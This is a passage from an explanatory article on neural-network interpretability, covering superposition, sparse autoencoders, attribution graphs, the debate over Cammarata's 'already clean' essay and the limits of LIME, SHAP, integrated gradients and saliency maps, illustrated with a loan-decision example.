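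Large networks have room for far more features. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two random directions are nearly perpendicular and typically interfere by only about 0.03, so the layer could hold many more than 1,000 features without much confusion, as long as few are present at once.

Neuron A in the table fires strongly for cats and weakly for boats and violins, so someone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. The simplest has two features, "cat" at (0.71, 0.71) and "boat" at (0.71, −0.71). Neuron A fires for both, yet the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons, so anyone who found the right axes could separate the two perfectly. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, draws the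 same distinction in his glossary, but according to the paper, many researchers and their funders treat the two ideas as one. The confusion matters because much of the field took the cat-and-car neuron, which was evidence of polysemanticity, as evidence of superposition.

### Unpacking the layers with a second network

If superposition is right, single neurons are the wrong thing to study, and researchers should look for the directions instead. Their main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. It converts a layer's activity, a, into a much longer list of numbers, and then tries to rebuild the activity from that list:

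fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·a + bᵢ)

rebuilt activity = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Each f is the strength of one candidate feature, and each d is the direction that goes with it. Training adjusts all the other settings (the w's, b's, d's and c) to make this total as small as possible:

(distance between real and rebuilt activity)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The researchers choose the number λ, which sets the balance between the two. On the two-neuron layer above, a successful autoencoder would find the five directions of the pentagon but would not name them. A person or another AI model has to look at what makes each f rise and decide what it stands for, such as "cat".

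In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They extracted many features that people could interpret, including one for God. The neurons themselves were much harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied the method to the model where the problem of uninterpretable neurons had first come up, and found features that no single neuron had revealed.

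By May 2024 Anthropic had extracted millions of features from Claude Sonnet, a model it was then selling to customers. One feature represented unsafe code. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* reported that researchers could amplify it to make the model write code with an exploitable bug, or suppress it to get harmless code. Because changing the feature changed the output, the experiment shows that the model uses the feature. A convincing label is weaker evidence, since it only describes what the feature tends to accompany.

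### Tracing one answer

A list of features doesn't show how the model arrived at a particular answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method that comes closer. For a single prompt, researchers replace the model's neurons with learned features, record which features are active, and calculate how much each one contributed to later features and to the next word. They draw these contributions as arrows, discard the weak ones, and call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. It resembles the attributions from the introduction but also includes scores for the steps between the input and the output.

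In the best-known example, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to rhyme the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it answered with a line about a starving rabbit. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the researchers found activity for words that rhyme with "grab it" at the break between the two lines, before Claude had written any of the second. They had expected the model to settle on a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. Nobody could have discovered the early activity from the poem, which would have read the same either way.

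The rabbit was one of the successes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), one of the two papers, Lindsey and colleagues reported that, by their own judgement, their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. That is remarkable for a problem that had seen almost no progress ten years earlier, but it is a low rate for anyone who has to give everyone an explanation, as a bank does.

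### Why researchers lost confidence in the features

These attribution graphs are only as good as their features, which many researchers had come to doubt by 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* lists the disappointments. Teams that mapped the same model got different maps, a version of the non-uniqueness problem from the previous section. Features turned out to be vaguer than their labels. The one for God might fire on any faintly religious or awestruck text, and sometimes on text with no visible connection to either. Some standard scores for autoencoders also did not reliably distinguish artefacts of the method from features the network had learned.

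The autoencoder also leaves out some of the model's activity. Researchers can measure how much this matters by putting the rebuilt activity back into the language model in place of the real activity and seeing how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimates that doing this with a state-of-the-art autoencoder in just one layer usually reduces a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thinks people outside the field miss this because papers report the damage on a misleading scale. A rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but it is a lot worse, because the last improvements take the most computing power to obtain. He extrapolated his figure from known trends rather than measuring it directly. If it is even roughly right, the named features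 account for what a much weaker model could do, and the rest of the model's ability lies in what the autoencoder lost. Olah has a similar worry. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that a large fraction of what is in networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Incomplete features could still be useful, but they have done badly in practical tests too. They are usually compared with linear probes. To build a simple probe for cats, a researcher averages the model's activity over many texts about cats and treats the result as the direction for "cat", which requires no second network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that probes on the raw activity were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than probes built on autoencoder features, especially with kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team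 gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority afterwards. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated rap verses about the field, makes fun of autoencoders for losing to simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for finding concepts in language models and using them to steer the models.

A probe detects only what the researcher thought to look for, so it can't replace a map of everything in the network. But these results removed the main practical argument for making such maps.

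### "Already clean"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that superposition, the original explanation for InceptionV1, was wrong. He argues that the neurons of modern networks mostly make sense as they are, and that researchers can therefore study them directly. He calls this a working hypothesis. Cammarata had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, an interpretability startup with an obvious interest in optimistic findings about the field. OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

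Cammarata begins with the cat-and-car neuron. After years of looking at the same grid of images, he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they could all share, and decided it was a V shape. A cat's pointed face has one, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes lower its output. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this type, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

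"V shape" is more than a clever redescription of "cats and cars" because it also gives a reason to expect the neuron to fire for the pool table and the dobermann. Cammarata has since softened the claim a little. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October says the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

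A single neuron is little evidence about a whole network, so the essay's evidence on InceptionV1 as a whole is more important. Originally, almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata blames design flaws that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the result look even worse. He retrained the model with the same size and training data, but added improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons. He then judged 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

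He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This comes close to a direct test, because superposition implies that a network with too few neurons will start to use the same neuron for unrelated things. By his account, the small versions did not do this. They had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where the larger versions had several neurons for particular cars. If other researchers confirm this, InceptionV1 will be hard to defend as an example of superposition. It would mean that a large image model trained on real pictures works differently from the toy networks, which did pack in extra features.

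The essay also revisits the circuit that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. According to the essay, no later neuron recovers it, and its author knows of no other published circuit with the same form.

### How a neuron gets from "iy" to "do it yourself"

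Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts training by detecting one pattern, then adds related patterns, then others related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two triggers that seem unrelated, and would need to watch the training to see how one led to the other.

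Another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on apparently random strings of characters from web addresses and on some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the web addresses, they also contained "pr" words. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated triggers until he noticed that the word "boat" often followed them. The software had missed this because it looked only at the text before each trigger.

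These cases support his view that people often call a neuron polysemantic because they haven't found the explanation yet. They also expose a weakness in the theory, because a determined researcher can usually find some chain of associations between almost any two things. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as related, it is not obvious what would count as unrelated. Training records can help, since a chain that was visible as it formed is less likely to be invented. Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict how the neuron will respond to untried inputs. The essay's examples don't establish how often explanations of ordinary neurons would pass such tests.

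### What the percentages count

The essay's most widely repeated result is a set of percentages, and they look like an enormous advance on 2023:

| Work | Model | What it counted | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project started by Cammarata, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | neurons | the project's most generous measure of interpretability | about 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
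| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles | one main job | about 90% |

The 70% comes from Hindustan Times, which also puts the number of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, at 307,200. Cammarata estimates that about another 7% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and has promised a companion paper with the details.

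The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and Cammarata himself argues that bigger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. They also count different things. A neuron in a model like Qwen can have positive or negative values, and each side is called a pole. If a neuron has one meaning when positive and another when negative, counting poles can give two successes where counting neurons might give a failure.

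Comparing the two results for GPT-2 XL removes both of these problems, and the difference between 1.7% and 70% is still huge. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. But the standard also changed. The 2023 project had a language model write an explanation of each neuron, then graded the explanation by how well it predicted when the neuron would fire. A neuron with one main meaning can still score poorly on this test if nobody can state the meaning precisely enough to predict the neuron's output. Part of the increase must come from better tools, which Cammarata considers a large part of his point, and part from an easier test. To measure each part, someone would have to apply one standard to both sets of explanations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the essay in his newsletter thezvi, thought it a solid contribution but also warned that the 1.7% and 90%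 figures were not directly comparable.

The 90% figure also depends on whether weak firing counts. Neurons often fire weakly for a wider range of things than they fire strongly for. The *Titanic* neuron fires strongly for the ship, but it can also fire weakly for sea voyages in general or steam engines. Counting weak firing lowers the share of neurons with a single meaning. Cammarata acknowledges this in a note and adds that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures in small sets he examined more closely, counting only strong firing. He thinks no single score matters much, but he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

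### The objections

Some of the first reactions were ecstatic, particularly at OpenAI, where one employee suggested people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Specialists in interpretability were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

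Cammarata had answered some of this in advance. He argues that why two closely related idioms share a neuron matters much more than whether one counts them as one thing or two. If they share it because they are similar, a person can hope to work out the connection, but there is no connection to find if they share it only because they rarely occur together. This is a fair reply to a complaint about counting, but it doesn't address neurons whose contents Nanda would not call similar.

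Nanda's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that researchers who can make sense of some of what a neuron does will still struggle to guarantee that they have the complete picture. A neuron with an innocent meaning may also do something quite different in combination with others. The two-switch network in the previous section is a small example. One of its units fires when at least one switch is on, and the other fires only when both are. Both meanings are clear, but nobody could work out from them alone that the network detects whether exactly one switch is on, because that also depends on the weight of −2 between the second unit and the output. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center may have had a similar gap in mind when he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, a remark reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post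 claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His number and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because researchers can label a neuron without understanding the calculation it is part of. Chris Potts of Stanford University was blunter and said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch.

Cammarata's answer about combinations is the most speculative part of his case. He expects understanding to compound, as in a crossword, where each answer limits the answers that can cross it. Full understanding of a network, which nobody has yet achieved for a large language model, might then be easier to reach than understanding of only the parts that people care about most, such as whatever leads a model to deceive. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels that idea highly speculative.

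### What neurons add to the output

The best outside evidence so far came a month later, from two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output, whereas most earlier work examined what makes it fire. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total that later layers use, so researchers can examine what a given neuron adds. They can then check the answer by switching the neuron off or moving its output to another layer.

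One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output, which connects two subjects that otherwise seem unrelated. An existing automated description of the neuron, based on when it fires, doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports Cammarata's advice to study neurons directly, but it doesn't confirm his percentages, because he counted neurons and they counted cases. A neuron that added "John" in one case and "bicycle" in another would pass their test both times, even though it has two meanings.

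Researchers also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so each fact was typically spread across them. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could still interpret them.

### What this gives the applicant

These researchers worked on models of images and language, where people can recognise a cat, a V shape or the name John. The bank's network works on incomes, debts and dates, and its units may well respond to combinations that have no everyday name. But suppose an engineer manages to label every unit. One fires for recent missed payments, another for short tenancies, and a third, which nobody intended, for certain postcodes.

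The third unit would give the regulator a reason to test whether the bank was treating some neighbourhoods worse than others, and the engineer could switch the unit off and count how many decisions changed. It wouldn't yet explain the woman's refusal, because all three units might have fired in her case, along with forty others, and she would still need to know which of them made the difference between a refusal and a loan. An attribution graph comes closest to showing this, since it traces a single output back through the network. At present, specialists build these graphs for prompts they choose themselves, and Anthropic reports that most of those prompts don't yield a satisfying one. So far, researchers can tell her something about the network's parts, but not why she was refused.

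## How the standard explanation methods work, and what is proved about them

The best-known post-hoc methods explain one decision by comparing the model's output for that case with its output for altered versions of it, not by searching for circuits or features. Most produce a short list of input variables with a number beside each, so their results look alike, but the numbers mean different things in different methods.

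A bank model with only two input variables is enough to show this. It gives every applicant one of four scores, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 0.6 or more:

| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High income | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The woman from the introduction has a high income but high debt, so she scores 0.5 and the bank refuses her. Her brother has a high income and low debt, so he scores 0.9 and gets his loan. For someone with neither advantage, a high income alone would add 0.3 to the score, low debt alone would add 0.1, and both together would add 0.7. The combination therefore adds 0.3 beyond the two separate effects, and the methods differ mainly in how they divide that 0.3 between income and debt.

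### LIME: a scorecard for one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It builds a simple stand-in for the model that only has to be roughly right near one case:

1. Make copies of the case with some items switched off, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph.
2. Run the model on every copy.
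3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a scorecard with a limited number of items to the model's outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

The last step looks for the scorecard that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ weight(z) × (model(z) − scorecard(z))², where weight(z) = exp(−distance² / width²)

The sum runs over the copies z. The brother has only four possible copies, counting the original. Suppose the original gets a weight of 1, the two copies with one change get 1/2 each, and the copy with both changes gets 1/4. The best-fitting scorecard then starts at 0.07 and adds 0.50 for a high income and 0.30 for low debt. It gives him 0.87, close to the true 0.9.

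Those scores depend on the width, which the user chooses. A very large width weights all the copies equally, and the scores become 0.45 and 0.25. A very small width counts almost only the nearest copies, and the scores approach 0.60 and 0.40. The model doesn't change, and nothing in it determines which width is right.

LIME can still produce useful leads. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. In one explanation, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone can check this by counting words, so LIME's scores hardly needed to be exact in this case.

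"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes two weaknesses of its method, LIME. Switching patches of a photograph on and off can't explain a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone isn't in any one patch. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful scorecard. One can still measure how badly the scorecard fits the altered copies of the case and report this with the explanation.

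### Shapley values and SHAP

In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Lundberg and Lee based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on his formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In SHAP, the players are the model's input variables, and the winnings are the rise in the model's score.

Imagine revealing the brother's details to the model one at a time. If his income comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, 0.45. For debt the gains are 0.1 and 0.4, and the average is 0.25. Together they make 0.7, which is the whole rise. With n input variables the formula is:

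φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here v(S) is the score when the model is given only the inputs in group S, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out input i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before i. With 20 inputs there are about a million groups, so in practice software estimates the values. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with different weights. In the loan example, these weights make the scorecard match 0.2 and 0.9 exactly and then fit the other two scores as closely as possible, which again gives 0.45 and 0.25.

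Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each input a score and add up the scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The total must match the model's output, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs.

These are reasonable conditions for dividing up a total, but they don't make the scores a measure of what the decision depended on. The brother would score 0.3 without his high income and 0.5 without his low debt. The bank would refuse him in either case, so the two were equally necessary for his loan. Yet his income is given 0.45 and his debt 0.25, from which a reader would naturally conclude that income mattered nearly twice as much.

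### Changing the baseline

A network needs a number for every input, so nobody can simply take income out. Something has to stand in for it, and researchers call the stand-in the baseline. So far this has been an applicant with a low income and high debt. Other choices give the brother different Shapley values:

| Baseline | Its score | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
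| High income, high debt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average of a group in which 80% have a high income and, independently, half have low debt | 0.61 | 0.105 | 0.185 | 0.29 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but income ranks first in two rows and debt in the other two. Debt ranks first in the last row only because most people in the group already have a high income.

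Against the first baseline, his sister's income scores +0.3 and her debt scores 0, because her debt is the same as the baseline's. The explanation therefore contains no reason against her, even though the bank refused her and her debt was the one thing keeping her from the loan. With her brother as the baseline, her income scores 0 and her debt scores −0.4, which is the answer she was looking for. Miller found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. The baseline determines which comparison the explanation makes, and she may never learn that someone chose it.

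The score for a partly known applicant depends on which group we average over. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average over people who share her known details. But suppose a model uses only income, and the people with low debt are exactly the people with a high income. Knowing the debt then reveals the income, so debt gets half the credit although the model never uses it. A common shortcut fills in the missing details at random, as though the inputs were independent. That gives unused inputs no credit, but it also runs the model on people who couldn't exist, such as tenants who pay a mortgage on the home they rent.

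### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

For most networks, a computer can quickly calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if one input changed slightly. A gradient map of a photograph colours each pixel by this rate. To use it on the loan model, let income (i) and low debt (d) run smoothly from 0 to 1:

score = 0.2 + 0.3i + 0.1d + 0.3id

This reproduces the four original scores. At the brother's position (1, 1) the rates are 0.60 for income and 0.40 for debt. They add up to 1.0, although his score rose by only 0.7, because the rates at his position are higher than the average rates along the way there.

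The mismatch can be much worse, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the rise, although it caused all of it. A bank's model could behave like this if income above some level stopped raising the score.

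Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ at (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On the brother's line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the rate for income grows from 0.3 to 0.6 and averages 0.45, while the rate for debt grows from 0.1 to 0.4 and averages 0.25. These averages match his Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. When the output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, which limits the output. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective. Their method, integrated gradients, takes much less computation, however, with only 20 to 300 calls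 to the network.

The scores also depend on the baseline, which is usually a black image for photographs. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with this baseline a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network recognised the object by its black parts.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that separated the attribution method's errors from the model's errors or from damage done by altering the picture. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that only this method satisfies their axioms. The paper gives four sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of methods. But someone who prefers the equal split in the example above can reject the axioms that rule it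 out.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual method looks for the nearest case that would have got a different decision:

find x′ that minimises distance(x, x′), subject to model(x′) ≥ 0.6

The sister would only have to reduce her debt, since with low debt she would score 0.9. An applicant with a low income and high debt would have to change both, because either improvement alone leaves the score under 0.6. The brother already has his loan, so in his case the search is for the smallest change that would lose it. There are two, a low income or high debt, and either change alone would be enough.

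This explanation needs a measure of distance instead of a baseline. When the inputs are amounts of money instead of yes-or-no answers, someone has to decide whether £4,000 less debt is a smaller change than £6,000 more income. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, point out that these methods also depend on assumptions about which inputs can change independently. An applicant who pays off her debt from her savings changes two inputs at once, and the drop in savings may prevent her approval.

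The choice of algorithm can change the answer completely. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compared the output of several algorithms for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One changed only the bank account entry, and another only the entry for other investments. A third changed all 14 variables, including the applicant's sex, and a fourth found no answer. The answers describe different routes to approval, so several can be true at once. But the bank chooses which answer to give, and the applicant will probably hear only one.

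### What the numbers mean

All five methods have now described the same approval. The last column gives the mistake that each result invites:

| Method | Result for the brother | Question it answers | Question it doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | income 0.50, debt 0.30 | Which simple scorecard best imitates the model near this case? | How does the model calculate its score? |
| SHAP | income 0.45, debt 0.25 | How much does each input add to the baseline's score, averaged over all orders? | Which input did the decision depend on most? |
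| Gradient | income 0.60, debt 0.40 | How fast would the score change if this input changed slightly? | How much of the score is due to this input? |
| Integrated gradients | income 0.45, debt 0.25 | How does the rise from the baseline divide up along a straight line? | Would a little more of this input help? |
| Counterfactual | losing either one brings refusal | What is the nearest case with a different decision? | What is the best thing for this person to do? |

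People also read all of these results as facts about the world outside the model. Suppose December bonuses inflate applicants' bank balances, and the model uses the month of application to correct for them. People who apply in December default no more often than anyone else, so the month alone does not predict default. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, researchers have shown that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all assign importance to suppressors. This can be a correct description of the model, which does use the month, but a loan officer would be wrong to conclude from it that December applicants are riskier.

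### Why SHAP scores can be no better than guessing

The applicant will probably read "income: +0.5" as a sign that more income would help. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of conclusion is unsafe for a large family of methods.

The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the baseline. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. The theorem also requires a class of models flexible enough to change in one region without changing in another, and neural networks easily meet this requirement.

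Two models that use nothing but income show the problem:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| £50,000 | 0.575 | 0.90 |
| £60,000 (applicant) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| £70,000 | 0.825 | 0.50 |

In model A, the score rises with income in a straight line. In model B, it rises faster, peaks at an income of £50,000 and then falls. A complete method must give income 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.5 in both models, because income is the only input. Yet earning £10,000 more would improve the applicant's score in model A and lose her the loan in model B, and nobody could tell from the 0.5 which model was scoring her.

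The same trick works on a model with more inputs if we add a new piece to it. The piece depends only on income, and it is zero for incomes near the applicant's but not at the baseline. By linearity, the piece's scores add to the old ones, and completeness fixes the total of the piece's scores. SHAP (in the version that fills in missing details independently) and integrated gradients assign that total to income, because the piece depends on nothing else. Changing the size of the piece can therefore push income's score up or down by any amount, while the model's output doesn't change for this applicant or others with similar incomes.

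Suppose someone sees only the attributions and has to decide whether more income would help. She could always answer yes, which would be right for every model like A and wrong for every model like B, or she could flip a coin. The theorem implies that no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better balance of right and wrong answers than this kind of guessing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* applies the result to three common uses of attributions: describing how a model behaves near a case, spotting inputs that the model shouldn't rely on, and telling people what to change.

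This is another worst-case result. On an ordinary scorecard, an input has the same effect everywhere, and its SHAP score does show whether it raises or lowers the result. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which need not add up to any particular total. They correctly show model A rising and model B falling at £60,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For this applicant, that means entering £70,000 and reading off the score.

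### Credit for something that made no difference

A second criticism comes from comparing Shapley values with the sufficient reasons described in the section on proofs, which are sets of input values that determine the output regardless of the other inputs. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason that would stop being sufficient if any part were removed. They look for models in which irrelevant inputs get nonzero Shapley values.

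One of their examples has three yes-or-no inputs and can be restated as a bank's rules. The bank approves existing customers who have a clean record and new customers who have a guarantor. It refuses an existing customer who has a missed payment and a guarantor. The guarantor is irrelevant, because being an existing customer without a clean record is enough for a refusal. But if every combination of answers is equally likely, the guarantor still gets a Shapley value of +0.125, compared with −0.25 for being an existing customer and −0.375 for the record.

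The +0.125 comes from averaging over the orders in which inputs can be added. In some orders, the guarantor is added before the applicant's status as an existing customer, and at that point a guarantor does improve the applicant's chances. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes-or-no models with any number of inputs, irrelevant inputs can even outrank relevant ones.

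Defenders of Shapley values can reply that they were meant to measure an input's average contribution, not its relevance in this sense, and that a guarantor does help on average. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and answers that the gap between contribution and relevance is too wide to dismiss. In a single model, an input that is crucial to the decision can have a score of zero, while one that plays no part in any explanation has the largest score. The defence is arithmetically sound, but it doesn't help the refused customer, who would read +0.125 to mean that the bank had taken his guarantor into account.

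Specialists still disagree about how much this matters. Sovrano and colleagues rated methods on whether they credit only inputs that influence the output and whether they leave any of those inputs out. They gave exact SHAP values 5 out of 5 on both criteria and LIME 2 on both. These scores are comparative judgements that the researchers revised from a first draft by ChatGPT. The scores rest partly on SHAP's axioms, which Huang and Marques-Silva's examples also satisfy.

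The critics have since tried to repair the method. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, trace the fault to v(S), the rule for scoring a group of known inputs, and not to Shapley's way of dividing the total. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) both propose new definitions. A rule that scores a group 1 if it settles the decision and 0 if it doesn't, for example, could help. Under this rule, the refused customer's guarantor scores 0 and the other two inputs score 0.5 each. The brother's income and debt also score 0.5 each, because he needed both. But the rule is hard to compute for networks, where Barceló and colleagues proved that checking whether a group settles the decision is coNP-complete.

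### When equally good models disagree

A preprint from May 2026 raises a problem that better scores for a single model can't remove. Suppose income and tax paid rise and fall together so closely that the bank could train two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on tax. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete. ("Complete" has a different meaning here, namely that the ranking puts one of any two inputs above the other.)

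The core proof takes four lines. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and tax first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking can't avoid the conflict by calling the two inputs tied. Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, has checked the proof, so a logical slip is unlikely. Lean can't check whether the definitions fit real banks, and the result holds only if two such models exist.

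If they do exist, a bank that retrains its model every few months could give the same applicant "low income" as the main reason for refusing her in March and "low tax payments" in June, even though her circumstances and the model's accuracy had not changed. The bank could instead average the scores over many models and report a tie. Her letter would then be more consistent, but it would no longer describe the model the bank used to refuse her.

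## Computer experiments that test explanations against the model

The proofs show that a method such as SHAP misleads for some models, but not how often the standard methods mislead for the networks people train. Researchers can't measure this by comparing each explanation with the true one, because nobody has the true one. The bank, for example, needs LIME or SHAP because it doesn't know why its network refused the woman.

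Researchers test explanations by setting up experiments in which they already know part of the answer. They destroy what a network has learned and check whether its explanations change, or they plant a clue in the training data and check whether the explanations reveal it. Much of this work uses photographs, for which the explanations are maps of pixel scores called saliency maps.

### Scrambling what the network has learned

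In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3, a widely used image-recognition network, with random numbers. They worked in 17 stages, starting from the output end, and made a new saliency map of the same photograph at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map of what it relied on should have looked completely different.

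Plain gradient maps changed when the weights changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's later layers to score whole regions of a picture. But guided backpropagation, which works out the gradient layer by layer and throws away negative values, produced almost the same bird whatever the weights were. An engineer couldn't use it to find a fault in a network, because an untrained network gives almost the same picture.

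Integrated gradients fell in between. After several stages the outline of the bird was still visible, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were no longer related to the original ones. The outline survives because black pixels score zero against a black baseline, whatever the weights are. Someone who sees a bird-shaped map will naturally assume that the network relied on the bird.

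For comparison, Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture. It uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

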